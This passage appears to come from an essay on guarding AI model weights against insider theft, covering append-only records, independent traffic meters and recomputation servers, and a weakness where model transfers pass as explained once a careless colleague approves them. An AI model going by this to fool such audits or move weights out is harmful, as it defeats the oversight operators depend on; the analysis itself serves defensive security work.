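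All three counts depend on records that nobody has falsified. An administrator who can edit the register, the key log and the traffic figures is in the same position as Smirnov, who both handled the uranium at Luch and accounted for it. The company can give each record to a different team and store it on equipment that can add entries but not change old ones. Redwood Research proposes splitting the signal from each outgoing cable and sending it to several independent meters, some built from different hardware. An insider would then have to falsify all their readings consistently. The server that recomputes replies must also be independent of the original server, because someone who controls both can make any reply pass.

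Recomputing replies is also mainly a defence against someone who has taken over a server that answers customers. An engineer with valid access has an easier route through the research systems, where staff move whole models between machines and sometimes to outside storage. Those transfers are files rather than replies, so there is no seed to check them against. A transfer counts as explained if somebody has approved it, so a theft also counts as explained if the engineer gets a careless colleague to approve it.
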